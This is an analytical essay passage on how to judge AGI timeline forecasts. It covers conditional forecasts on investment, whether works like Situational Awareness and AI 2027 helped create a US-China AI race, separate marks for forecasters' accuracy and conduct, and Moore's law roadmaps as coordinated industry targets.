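Something like this surely happens in AI, since company insiders see new models months before anybody else and help decide how much to spend. Capabilities also affect later investment in ways that outsiders can see. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, argues that rapid revenue growth keeps investors paying for chips, and that a company earning good margins can pay for more of its own research. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the computing power to build even better ones. Over five years, "high investment" is therefore partly a result of the progress that the forecaster is using it to predict.

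Forecasters can reduce the problem by predicting less far ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid forecasters who kept to short periods, over which new public health measures would have little time to take effect. The same approach could work for AI because hardware takes time to arrive. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year and building a data centre usually takes one to two years. A forecast for six months ahead can therefore hardly have affected the computing power available by its date. This approach doesn't help with long-range forecasts, such as a forecast of AGI in 2035.

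### Emissions scenarios and AI models

Climate scientists have used conditional forecasts for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Boeken and colleagues use as an example, forecasts temperatures under several emissions scenarios. If governments respond to its report by cutting emissions, the forecast for a lower-emissions scenario still applies. Scientists can also test an old climate model by running it with the emissions that actually occurred, which separates errors about the climate from errors about the economy.

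The comparison with climate makes AI forecasting look better than it is. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate regardless of who emits it or what they know, but the amount of AI progress a billion dollars buys depends heavily on both. AI companies may also invest more because they have private evidence of coming progress, whereas power companies don't decide how much coal to burn based on private evidence of coming warming.

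Still, many AI forecasters treat computing power or investment as a separate input. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* let users adjust its assumptions about investment, algorithmic progress, and the computing power needed for AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise considers separately whether companies will keep adding computing power at the current rate and what AI could do if they did.

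Tom Davidson's older model has already been through something like the climate scientists' test. With the settings he chose, it predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the same model, updated with the real figures, gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. A good part of any error in the 2040 date would therefore come from the inputs rather than from how the model turned them into capabilities. But algorithmic progress is partly a result of research, so updating that input corrects for more than a wrong assumption about what investors would do.

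*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* has a particularly clear conditional forecast. In it, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much computing power researchers have for experiments. Time horizons and computing power had both grown exponentially since about 2019. Under these assumptions, the growth rates must be proportional:

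future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth.

If compute growth halves, so does the growth of time horizons. The team then used OpenAI's spending projections, which implied that compute growth would slow from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if computing power kept growing at its old rate. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. Anyone can enter different spending on the team's website and get different dates. A grader in 2030 could therefore enter what companies actually spent and see how much of the forecast's error remained.

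Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same algorithms but differ in size. Time horizon rose with training compute in much the same way in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. The trend levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

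Later events suggest that the rule leaves something out. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's time horizons and computing power grew at nearly the same rate, with horizons doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. Wiblin reports that horizons have doubled every four months since mid-2024, or eightfold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew only about fourfold a year over roughly the same period. Extra computing power therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the acceleration. The cause may be better training methods or AI's own contribution to research, which the model excludes by assuming that researchers' labour is never the bottleneck.

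Some economists build models that calculate investment instead of taking it as an input from the user. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, does this by linking spending on AI to the output that automation produces. This captures the feedback from capabilities to investment, but the predictions about investors can be badly wrong. GATE concludes that the world should optimally invest $25 trillion in AI today, a result that Epoch AI, which built the model, calls dubious. Someone who graded only the AGI date from such a model would miss that problem.

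### What happens when spending stops growing so fast

Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, a critic argued that its timeline depended on growth in investment, so a small error in the date could become a very large one. AI that outperforms human programmers might arrive on time if it needed only the spending growth that companies could afford by 2027. If it needed one more year of growth, the money might run out first, and AGI might not come until the mid-2030s or later. The critic calculated that the scenario's growth rates implied that a single company would spend $183 billion on research in 2028, more than the $155 billion that venture capitalists invested in business software worldwide in 2024. One of the scenario's forecasters doubted that spending growth would drop so steeply, because if AGI looked close in 2027, revenue would be rising and investors would keep paying, even if spending grew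 more slowly.

The two sides agreed more than it seemed. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had also said that training budgets couldn't keep growing at the same pace. In a debate quoted in *What happens if we have another AI winter*, he extended the trend to a $500 billion training run in 2030 and said the technology companies couldn't afford it. Without a radical transformation of the economy by then, he expected "a bit of an AI winter". *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a more severe slowdown if that transformation doesn't come in time, estimating that it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in training compute.

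The critic's claims about funding have held up poorly so far. The critic doubted that OpenAI could raise as much money again, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of Anthropic's spending on computing power at fourfold a year. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports TrendForce's estimate that nine large cloud companies will raise their capital spending by 106% in 2026, to $957 billion. Revenue growth also didn't slow in the first half of 2026, although Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* had based its argument on that growth falling as the industry got bigger.

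Forecasters still expect a slowdown, but at a later date. Wen (2026), in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*, collected forecasts from several banks and research firms. JPMorgan expects AI capital spending to almost double in 2027, to $1.4 trillion, and to be nearly flat from quarter to quarter by early 2028. Morgan Stanley expects growth at the cloud companies to fall to 12% in 2028, and Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics expects AI investment to shrink by about 10% that year. Epoch AI thinks the leading companies can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, growing fourfold a year would require the industry to more than double its spending each year from a base of around $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

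Suppose AGI needs one more year of progress at the old pace when the slowdown begins. If the pace halves, AGI takes two years. For AGI to slip from 2028 to 2035, progress would have to fall to about an eighth of its old pace. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, computing power would then be growing by about 19% a year instead of fourfold. Even flat spending would probably allow faster growth than that, because chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year and new purchases add to the chips already installed. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029. A long delay is still possible if AI companies go bankrupt or if AGI needs much more than one extra year of progress. But a slowdown looks more likely than a sudden stop, and AI that does its own research could make the slowdown milder.

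The answer affects how harshly to judge a missed date. If the critic is right, someone who predicted AGI in 2027 could be wrong by eight years despite underestimating the necessary progress by only one year's worth. That would be a serious failure if judged by what happened, but the conditional forecast would be nearly right about the technology and wrong about how long investors would keep paying.

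### Conditions, excuses and untested forecasts

A forecaster can publish the parts of a forecast together with the total, as in 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. Most people who use a forecast want only the total. A student choosing a career can't choose how much companies invest in AI, and may not care whether AGI comes through heavy spending or clever ideas. But with the parts published, a reader who later learns that investment is booming can use only the part that still applies. Readers who can influence investment need the parts more than the total. A government considering limits on AI chips, for example, learns little from an average over worlds with and without the limits.

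A more serious worry is that forecasters will choose conditions that excuse their failures. The dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. On that assumption, Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace a company's software engineers was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. The AI Futures Project admitted that its earlier forecasts had been unclear about this assumption. Its documentation implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none.

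Stating the assumption was an improvement. It removes one way a forecast could affect its own outcome, since the condition would no longer hold if a warning led governments to restrict AI. In a comment under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the forecasters suggested leaving public awareness out of the grading because the pace of capabilities doesn't depend on whether the public knows about them. That is plausible if governments don't act on public concern, and the condition excludes cases where they do. However, "technically feasible" is hard for an outsider to check. Governments and companies will always have done something that slowed AI a little, and it isn't obvious whether investors losing patience in 2028 would count.

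A stricter condition would give a figure, a date and a source, for example "the nine cloud companies in TrendForce's count spend at least $1.5 trillion in 2027". The forecaster would also publish the probability that the condition holds. If it fails, the conditional forecast is void and earns no credit, but the investment forecast still gets a score. Someone who gave the spending target an 80% chance would score 0.64 if companies missed it, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. This penalty would discourage elaborate excuses, provided that graders count the investment forecast as seriously as the technical one. It also helps if the condition's date falls well before the capability's, so that achieving the capability can't raise the investment that supposedly explains it.

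Whatever condition is chosen, forecasts for the cases that don't occur can't be tested. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right for the conditions that can occur once it is published, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the conditions that can't occur once it is published. A forecaster might even gain by misreporting a forecast for a case that doesn't occur, which is one reason ordinary scoring rules can't in general guarantee honest conditional forecasts.

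Indirect evidence can help a little. Small and large models built with the same algorithms show what less training compute would have achieved, as in the tests on Llama and Qwen, but not which algorithms a poorer industry would have failed to discover. Another comparison is with China, which has roughly 12% of the world's computing power by the AI Futures Project's uncertain estimate, yet whose best models are by one measure only about seven months behind the best American ones. This is weak evidence that money matters less than it seems, because Chinese developers can learn from expensive American models that wouldn't have existed if everyone had spent less.

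## The case for judging forecasts by their effects

A forecaster can be right about what an investment will produce and still do damage. Suppose a forecaster tells two rival governments that whichever first spends a trillion dollars on AI will have AGI by 2030. Both believe it and start spending, and each cuts its safety testing to stay ahead of the other. If AGI then arrives in 2030, the forecaster gets a perfect score both for predicting the outcome and for predicting the outcome given the investment.

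People who find this result absurd tend to think of publishing a timeline as an act, so they hold forecasters responsible for its foreseeable consequences as well as its accuracy. We already expect something like this of journalists. If a reporter has solid evidence that a bank is short of cash, most editors would want to discuss how depositors might react before printing the story.

### Being wrong and being believed

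The philosopher Richard Rudner made a related argument about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted far more confidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

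Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let readers decide what to do about it, as a forecaster who publishes "30% by 2035" seems to do. But Heather Douglas, who revived the subject in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointed out that scientists make risky judgements long before they reach a final number. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists looking at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which growths were malignant. Counting the doubtful growths as cancer raises the chance that regulators will restrict a harmless dose, and leaving them out raises the chance that regulators will permit a harmful one.

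Timeline forecasters face similar choices, such as which definition of AGI to use and whether to lead with the median date or the most likely year. Kokotajlo and colleagues put their most likely year in the title of *AI 2027*, although their medians were later. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive. Even if all their probabilities were honest, many readers could still have come away with too early a date.

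By Rudner's argument, how probable a forecast must be before it is worth publishing depends on how harmful an error would be. Suppose a warning that AGI will arrive by 2030 does 9 units of good if it is correct, because governments prepare, and 1 unit of harm if it is false, because they waste money. If the forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a probability *q*, publishing does more good than harm when 9*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 10%. A more harmful false alarm would raise this threshold, and a more harmful missed warning would lower it.

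The cost of being believed works differently, because a forecast can set off a race whether or not it is correct. If publishing does *R* units of harm either way, the condition becomes

9*q* − (1 − *q*) − *R* > 0, or *q* > (1 + *R*) / 10.

The forecaster needs to be more than 50% confident when *R* is 4, and no amount of confidence is enough when *R* is 9. Better research would reduce the chance of a mistake but would not change *R*, so inductive risk alone can't justify keeping quiet about a forecast that is probably right. Justifying that silence requires a further premise that people should sometimes withhold the truth because of what others will do with it. Most people accept this premise for a nerve agent recipe, but it is much more contentious for a forecasted date.

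### How a race could confirm its own forecast

Critics accuse *Situational Awareness* more often than any other forecast of doing harm by being believed. Aschenbrenner predicted much more in it than a date for AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts his warnings that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He recommended that the United States build enough computing power and energy supply to win.

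Aschenbrenner's critics say the trouble starts when he presents a race between the United States and China as a plain description of the world. One of them counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". This critic relied on securitisation theory, a school of thought in international relations, which holds that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the audience agrees. Governments can then take measures that would normally be unthinkable. For example, nobody expects a country to bomb a power station across the border because its pollution kills ten people a year, but if a missile from the same place kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility. The critic thought Aschenbrenner was trying to turn AI into a security matter while writing as though it already were one.

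The description then encourages each side to race. American officials who accept it spend more and regulate less, and Chinese officials who watch them do so have reason to respond. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), compares this to the security dilemma, in which one state takes measures it considers defensive, a rival sees them as a threat, and both end up less safe. A second critic of *Situational Awareness* thought it hardly mattered whether Xi Jinping read the essay, because the danger was that Washington would adopt its assumptions and Beijing would then copy Washington. This critic thought China often followed the West, including in deciding when to hold back. When a Chinese scientist produced the first gene-edited babies, Western ethicists were appalled, and China imprisoned him for three years instead of starting a programme to produce exceptionally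 intelligent children.

Finally, each round of spending looks like proof that the race was real all along, just as the stockpiles did for Merton's two nations. Arbel and Tokson add that racing ahead can help a rival catch up. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept quiet about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. The essay's dates may also be self-fulfilling. If AGI by about 2027 requires an enormous government project, and no government would pay for one without a national security argument, then anyone who makes that argument successfully brings AGI closer.

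Aschenbrenner knew about at least part of this risk. When an interviewer asked whether the essay might draw China's attention to AI, he acknowledged a difficult trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read it. So he can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the effect.

### Has the loop closed?

The American half of the loop is much easier to find than the Chinese half. Later in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China's public statements and behaviour do not obviously suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first, although it may feel forced to if the idea of a race takes hold. According to Transformer, China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI, and its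 government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort would need. *AI 2027* predicted that China would have a merged national effort by mid-2026, which would have fitted the critics' fears much better than what has happened.

According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the real race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States. Published timelines might also influence that race, but it doesn't depend on a narrative about China.

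Talk of an AI race predates Aschenbrenner's essay. In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence contractors and technology executives soon warned of defeat. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative and of an actual race, including less care about safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy. Their paper is evidence that the idea was already widespread, which weakens the case for blaming the essay for it, but it also supports the criticism that Aschenbrenner should have known the dangers of repeating it.

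Defenders of the essay can reply that if China was going to race anyway, silence would only have left the United States unprepared. Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to notice AGI on their own once AI companies were earning huge revenues and automating software engineering. He also thought that a healthy American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt this plan would work, because it assumes that China wouldn't attack first, that it would then accept American terms, and that the United States would use its lead to work on safety. They think the current administration has shown little interest in doing so.

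Much therefore depends on what Beijing would do if Washington had never adopted this way of thinking, which nobody can observe. One reader defended the essay more simply, arguing that its claims about the race were factual and that anyone who thought them false should show why. That is a fair answer to people who disliked the essay's tone, but not to the objection about its effects, which would apply even if every claim were true.

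### The forecasters' replies

*AI 2027*, whose scenario also depends on a race with China, anticipates the accusation and describes the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation". A footnote, quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, acknowledges that some people mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. It "emphatically" denies doing this and expresses hope that the scenario won't happen. The project also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which might have kept readers from treating its own as the only possible future.

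AI Futures Project has since kept its recommendations separate from its predictions. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

The critic in *se gyges response to ai 2027* still objected that readers had taken the scenario as a recommendation, whatever its writers intended, and as a warning about China more than about unsafe AI. The critic's main evidence was an interview in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read the scenario. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China would not pause, and that Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A commenter drew the opposite lesson from the same answer, arguing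 that officials in Washington had seen every new technology as a contest with China for a decade, so it was a remarkable success for one piece of writing if a vice-president would even consider a pause.

Another critic called *AI 2027* an advocacy document because of its design. Readers click a red button for a bad ending or a green button for a better one, and in the better ending the White House centralises computing power and brings in outside oversight. The authors say they wrote the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome as well, and that they want to start a conversation about how to steer towards good futures. So they wanted to affect events, though not by making their forecast come true. That distinction seems reasonable, but it means they can't object to being judged partly by their forecast's effects.

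A stronger defence of forecasters is that if careful ones withhold their estimates for fear of starting a race, officials will still hear from people with something to sell. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Officials who hear such a pitch need estimates from people who aren't asking them for money.

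People also have some claim to honest estimates of a technology that could take their jobs or, according to many of those building it, kill them. If only insiders know that a company expects AGI in three years, they can move their savings and lobby for the laws they want while everyone else plans for a normal future.

### Who gains from a timeline

Short timelines are worth a lot of money to AI companies. An investor will pay more for a share in AGI that is three years away than thirty. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that AGI would arrive within five years. Defence contractors gain from talk of a race. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the head of Scale AI, a company with large Pentagon contracts, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must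 win the "AI war".

The arms race narrative also helps opponents of regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on AI safety testing would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the narrative as a political tool that officials and companies use to limit regulation at home and reduce international agreements to unenforceable statements.

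Some businesses have a commercial interest in long timelines. Chipmakers want to sell advanced chips to China, and the case for stopping them is strongest if AGI is close. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction.

Campaigners have interests too, since an organisation that warns of catastrophe attracts more donors and attention when people are frightened. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that such warnings can also help AI companies. If people imagine AI as an all-powerful machine, governments compete to control it, investors fund it, and regulation looks like a handicap. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that hypothetical future systems divert attention and regulation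 from people whom AI already harms. Those who work on present harms also compete for that attention.

A motive to exaggerate is not evidence that a forecast is wrong. In Todd's comparison, company leaders made more accurate forecasts than superforecasters and the public, who had far less at stake. Ignoring every forecaster with a financial interest would have left someone badly informed about the past two years.

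How the forecaster gains matters more. A person who has bet on AGI by 2030 gets paid only if it arrives, so the bet gives them a reason to be accurate. But someone who holds shares in chipmakers can profit as soon as other people believe the forecast and buy the shares from them, which gives them a reason to be persuasive. An investment fund like the one Aschenbrenner launched shortly after publishing his essay can have both incentives, depending on how long it keeps its shares.

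Transformer's article is an example of useful disclosure. It traces part of Washington's thinking about AGI to research groups funded by Open Philanthropy, and discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder. Readers then know which passages to check, although they can't judge from the disclosure alone whether the article is fair.

### When another estimate changes nothing

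Some campaigners think that publishing more AGI timelines does little good, in which case even a small harm would be hard to justify. One campaigner for a pause in AI development argues that the risk has been high enough to act on for at least two years, and that a good plan shouldn't depend on whether AGI is expected in 2028 or 2031. Worse, people react to each new estimate by dropping useful projects. For example, someone whose work would have the most effect in 2029 hears that AGI may come in 2028 and spends months looking for a quicker project, which is usually less valuable even over the shorter period.

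A forecast affects a decision only if it changes which option is best. Suppose a long project is worth 10 if AGI comes after 2029 and 2 if it comes sooner, while a quick project is worth 5 either way. The long project is better if the chance of AGI coming after 2029 is above 37.5%. A new forecast that lowers this chance from 70% to 60% doesn't change the decision, however good the research behind it, but one that lowers it from 40% to 35% makes the quick project the better choice.

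The campaigner's argument is therefore strongest for people who have already committed to a plan that works on almost any timeline. A forecaster replied that most people in government have made no such commitment. They have many other problems, and careful forecasts have persuaded some of them to take AGI seriously at all. The campaigner answered that dates mainly create panic and invite people to quibble about the model. Both effects are plausible, and they probably occur in different readers.

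### Unforeseeable effects and convenient falsehoods

Anyone who judges forecasts by their effects has to decide which effects are good, and experts disagree even about whether speeding up AGI would be dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the world more stable, because the danger of miscalculation is greatest during the long uncertain period before AGI arrives. Miles Brundage's paper in the same collection is titled "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster". If *Situational Awareness* brought AGI forward by a year, Kreps might count that in its favour and Brundage might count it against.

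Politicians have also used the race story to support opposite policies. From 2022, under President Biden, officials who feared losing a race to AGI restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. Under President Trump, officials who also wanted to beat China cut regulation at home and loosened some of the chip controls. An author writing in 2024 could have foreseen that the story would stay influential, but could hardly have foreseen that officials who told it would loosen the controls.

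Forecasters have little control over how others report their work. The *Irish Examiner* ran the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" above a report of Kokotajlo's revised estimate of when AI would write code without human help. It would be harsh to mark Kokotajlo down for that headline.

Judging forecasts by their effects would also reward useful lies. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 but thinks that publishing 10% would keep governments calm and companies careful. If only effects count, the forecaster should publish 10%. A campaigner with the same belief who thinks that fear would lead to better laws should publish 90%. Once readers notice, they will correct every forecast for the forecaster's presumed motives, including an honest 50%. Nobody will then be able to give a warning that people take at face value,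 even when a warning would do the most good.

### Separate marks for accuracy and conduct

Douglas's later work suggests a way to consider a forecast's effects without rewarding lies. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she allowed values an indirect role in assessing evidence, where they help decide how much evidence is enough. She ruled out a direct role, in which a scientist reaches a conclusion because it would be welcome. For AI timelines, this means a forecaster may consider the consequences when deciding whether to publish, which date to put in the title and what warnings to attach, but must give the probability they believe.

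Graders could then give separate marks for accuracy and conduct. The accuracy mark would be based on outcomes or conditional forecasts and would ignore motives and consequences. The conduct mark would depend on what the forecaster knew and did at the time of publication, so that nobody gains or loses by luck. It could cover whether the headline matched the forecaster's real beliefs, whether readers could tell predictions from recommendations, whether the forecaster had considered how rivals would react, and whether they disclosed who was paying them and what they stood to gain if people believed them.

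*AI 2027* would score well for separating prediction from recommendation and less well for its title, with some credit for the later correction. *Situational Awareness* predicted computing power and investment well, and it should keep its mark for accuracy regardless of how the rest is judged. It would score lower on conduct because Aschenbrenner described a race and urged his own side to win it in the same essay, although he was open about what he wanted. Altman's reported briefing in 2017 would score worst, if the official was right that it was a sales pitch.

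Forecasters should get only a little credit for stating good intentions, because such statements are easy to write and Vance's answer suggests that readers may not absorb them. They deserve more credit for practical steps, such as publishing several equally prominent scenarios, including some without a race, or showing a draft to people in the rival country before it comes out. They can also leave something out without lying about the rest. The critic who worried about Beijing copying Washington suggested that American AI companies improve their security quietly, without announcing that AI had become a military matter. But outsiders can't check a quiet warning, and the people who receive it may have the most to gain from acting on it first.

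## The case for treating forecasts as shared targets: Moore's law

Kokotajlo and colleagues denied trying to make their forecast come true, but chipmakers spent decades openly trying to do so with Moore's law, the expectation that the number of components on a chip will double every year or two. It began in a magazine as one engineer's guess about the next ten years. By the 1990s, hundreds of engineers were meeting to work out what each part of the industry had to do to keep the doubling going.

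A forecast like this is more like a railway timetable than a weather forecast. When a train arrives on time, people don't credit the timetable with foresight, because the railway runs its trains to match it. Passengers care whether the trains can keep to the schedule, whether the connections work, and whether the line goes where they want to go. Similarly, people who see some forecasts as shared targets judge them by whether the target was feasible, whether it coordinated people's efforts well, and whether it was worth reaching.

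### From 60 components to 65,000

In 1965, *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, head of the research laboratory at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls that integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon, then cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts. The armed forces were the main buyers. Moore wanted to tell readers that integrated circuits would become the cheaper option.

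Moore argued that much of a chip's cost didn't depend on how many components it held, so adding components made each one cheaper. But a bigger chip was more likely to contain a flaw that ruined it, so beyond some point the cost per component rose again. Each year, therefore, some number of components gave the lowest cost per component, and better manufacturing kept raising that number. Moore plotted a few points, from a single transistor in 1959 to a device with about 60 components that Fairchild hadn't yet released. The number of components had roughly doubled every year, so he extended the trend by another ten years. Ten more doublings, a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, gave about 65,000 components in 1975.

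Moore's prediction was right. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) reports that a memory chip due out in 1975 had almost 65,000 components. Moore, who had by then co-founded Intel, gave a talk that year on how the industry had done it. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) gives his breakdown. Since about 1960, larger chips had multiplied the number of components by 20, smaller components had multiplied it by 32, and what Moore called cleverness, mainly designers wasting less space, had multiplied it by about 100. He thought designers could gain at most another factor of four that way, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s.

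Moore predicted the new rate correctly, but the slowdown came earlier than he expected. He had thought a new kind of memory chip would keep the yearly doubling going for about five more years. Particles from the chips' packaging erased the stored data, Intel gave up on the design, and the slowdown began at once. Over five years, yearly doubling would have multiplied the number of components by 32, whereas doubling every two years multiplies it by less than six. Moore wrote of this mistake, "I knew too much," because he had relied on products that only insiders had seen.

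The best-known version of the law, doubling every 18 months, matches neither of Moore's predictions. Flamm traces it to memory chips, whose capacity typically quadrupled every three years, and notes that it also falls midway between the two.

### Why a believed date is valuable

A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and designs from different companies. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that a change to one manufacturing step forces changes in the steps before and after it. Companies have to plan these changes years ahead, often without knowing exactly what the others are doing, so they need a common target.

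Suppose a chipmaker, a toolmaker and a materials supplier can each plan to be ready in two years or in three. If all three are ready in two years, each earns 10. A firm that hurries to be ready in two years when another isn't earns only 2, because its expensive new product sits unused. A firm that plans for three years earns 7 whatever the others do. If a firm thinks there is a probability *q* that both the others will be ready in two years, it should hurry when

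10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 7, or *q* > 62.5%.

If the others decide independently, the firm has to be about 79% sure of each. With ten other firms instead of two, it has to be more than 95% sure of each. Few managers could be that confident, so the firms will probably all plan for three years, even though they would all earn more by being ready in two. A published date can get them to hurry together if everybody believes it. Either date is a fixed point, meaning that it will be right if everyone expects it.

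Toolmakers and chipmakers want each other to be on time, but rival chipmakers don't, so a common schedule affects rivals differently. Flamm thinks chipmakers in the 1980s kept to Moore's law because they expected their competitors to, even though a different schedule might have been more profitable if everyone else had gone slower. The penalty for falling behind was severe because outdated technology fitted fewer components onto each acre of silicon, which Moore liked to price at roughly a billion dollars.

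Running ahead of the schedule could be just as damaging. Around 1980, most American companies developing 64-kilobit memory chips tried techniques intended for the next generation, which caused delays. Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for memory chips. When nearly all chipmakers were American, a delay like this would have postponed the whole generation. Foreign competition kept it on schedule, even though the two countries had no joint plan.

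### The roadmaps

The Japanese success frightened American companies into planning together. In 1987 they formed SEMATECH, a research consortium that the Defense Department half funded. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe the planning exercises that followed, several of which they helped to run. At a workshop in 1991, nearly 100 people concluded that the industry could make chips with features of 0.12 microns (120 nanometres) by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts. Many people in the industry doubted that going faster would pay.

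Moore chaired a larger workshop in Texas in November 1992, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government drew up a 15-year roadmap. Separate groups covered subjects such as lithography (the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon), and they had to make their plans fit together. The roadmap also divided up the cost of processing a silicon wafer, allowing 35% for lithography. Anyone in the world could get a free copy.

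The next roadmap, in 1994, assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years, with complexity quadrupling every three. Many experts doubted this. But the participants couldn't agree on how fast progress would slow, so they kept the old rate. As predictions, the roadmap's dates turned out to be too late, and the errors grew:

| Feature size | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Date of introduction |
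|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometres | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nanometres | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nanometres | 2004 | 2001 |

The 1991 workshop's goal, which the industry had thought too expensive, was the better forecast.

Moore believes the roadmap's regularity caused the acceleration. Once everyone knew that a new generation would arrive every three years, companies tried to get ahead by producing one every two years. Flamm is less sure. SEMATECH had made faster introductions a goal in 1992, and toolmakers may have sped up because major customers announced they wanted new equipment sooner. But Korean and Taiwanese companies were also becoming serious competitors, which would have pushed American firms to hurry anyway.

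The effect on prices could have been large. Using typical figures for memory chips, Flamm calculated that a new generation every three years would cut the cost of a component by 30% a year, and one every two years by 41%. Prices fell by more than 60% a year in the late 1990s, which Flamm attributed partly to temporary causes such as swings in demand.

In 1998 the American industry invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the roadmap became international. Each edition, Kyu explains in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, listed hundreds of technical requirements for the next 15 years and coloured them by difficulty. White meant manufacturers already had a solution, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody did. Engineers called the red area the "red brick wall". It showed universities and government laboratories where to look for new ideas while there was still time. In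 the 2001 edition, the wall for memory cell size was 12 years away. Researchers had a solution by 2007, and the industry got past the wall by 2013.

By 2017, the predicted limit on shrinking components was only four years away. The international roadmap had ended in 2015, and its replacement, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, covered more than shrinking components. Since 2005, planners had been discussing other ways to improve chips, such as putting sensors and radio circuits in the same package as a processor.

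### What kept the trend going?

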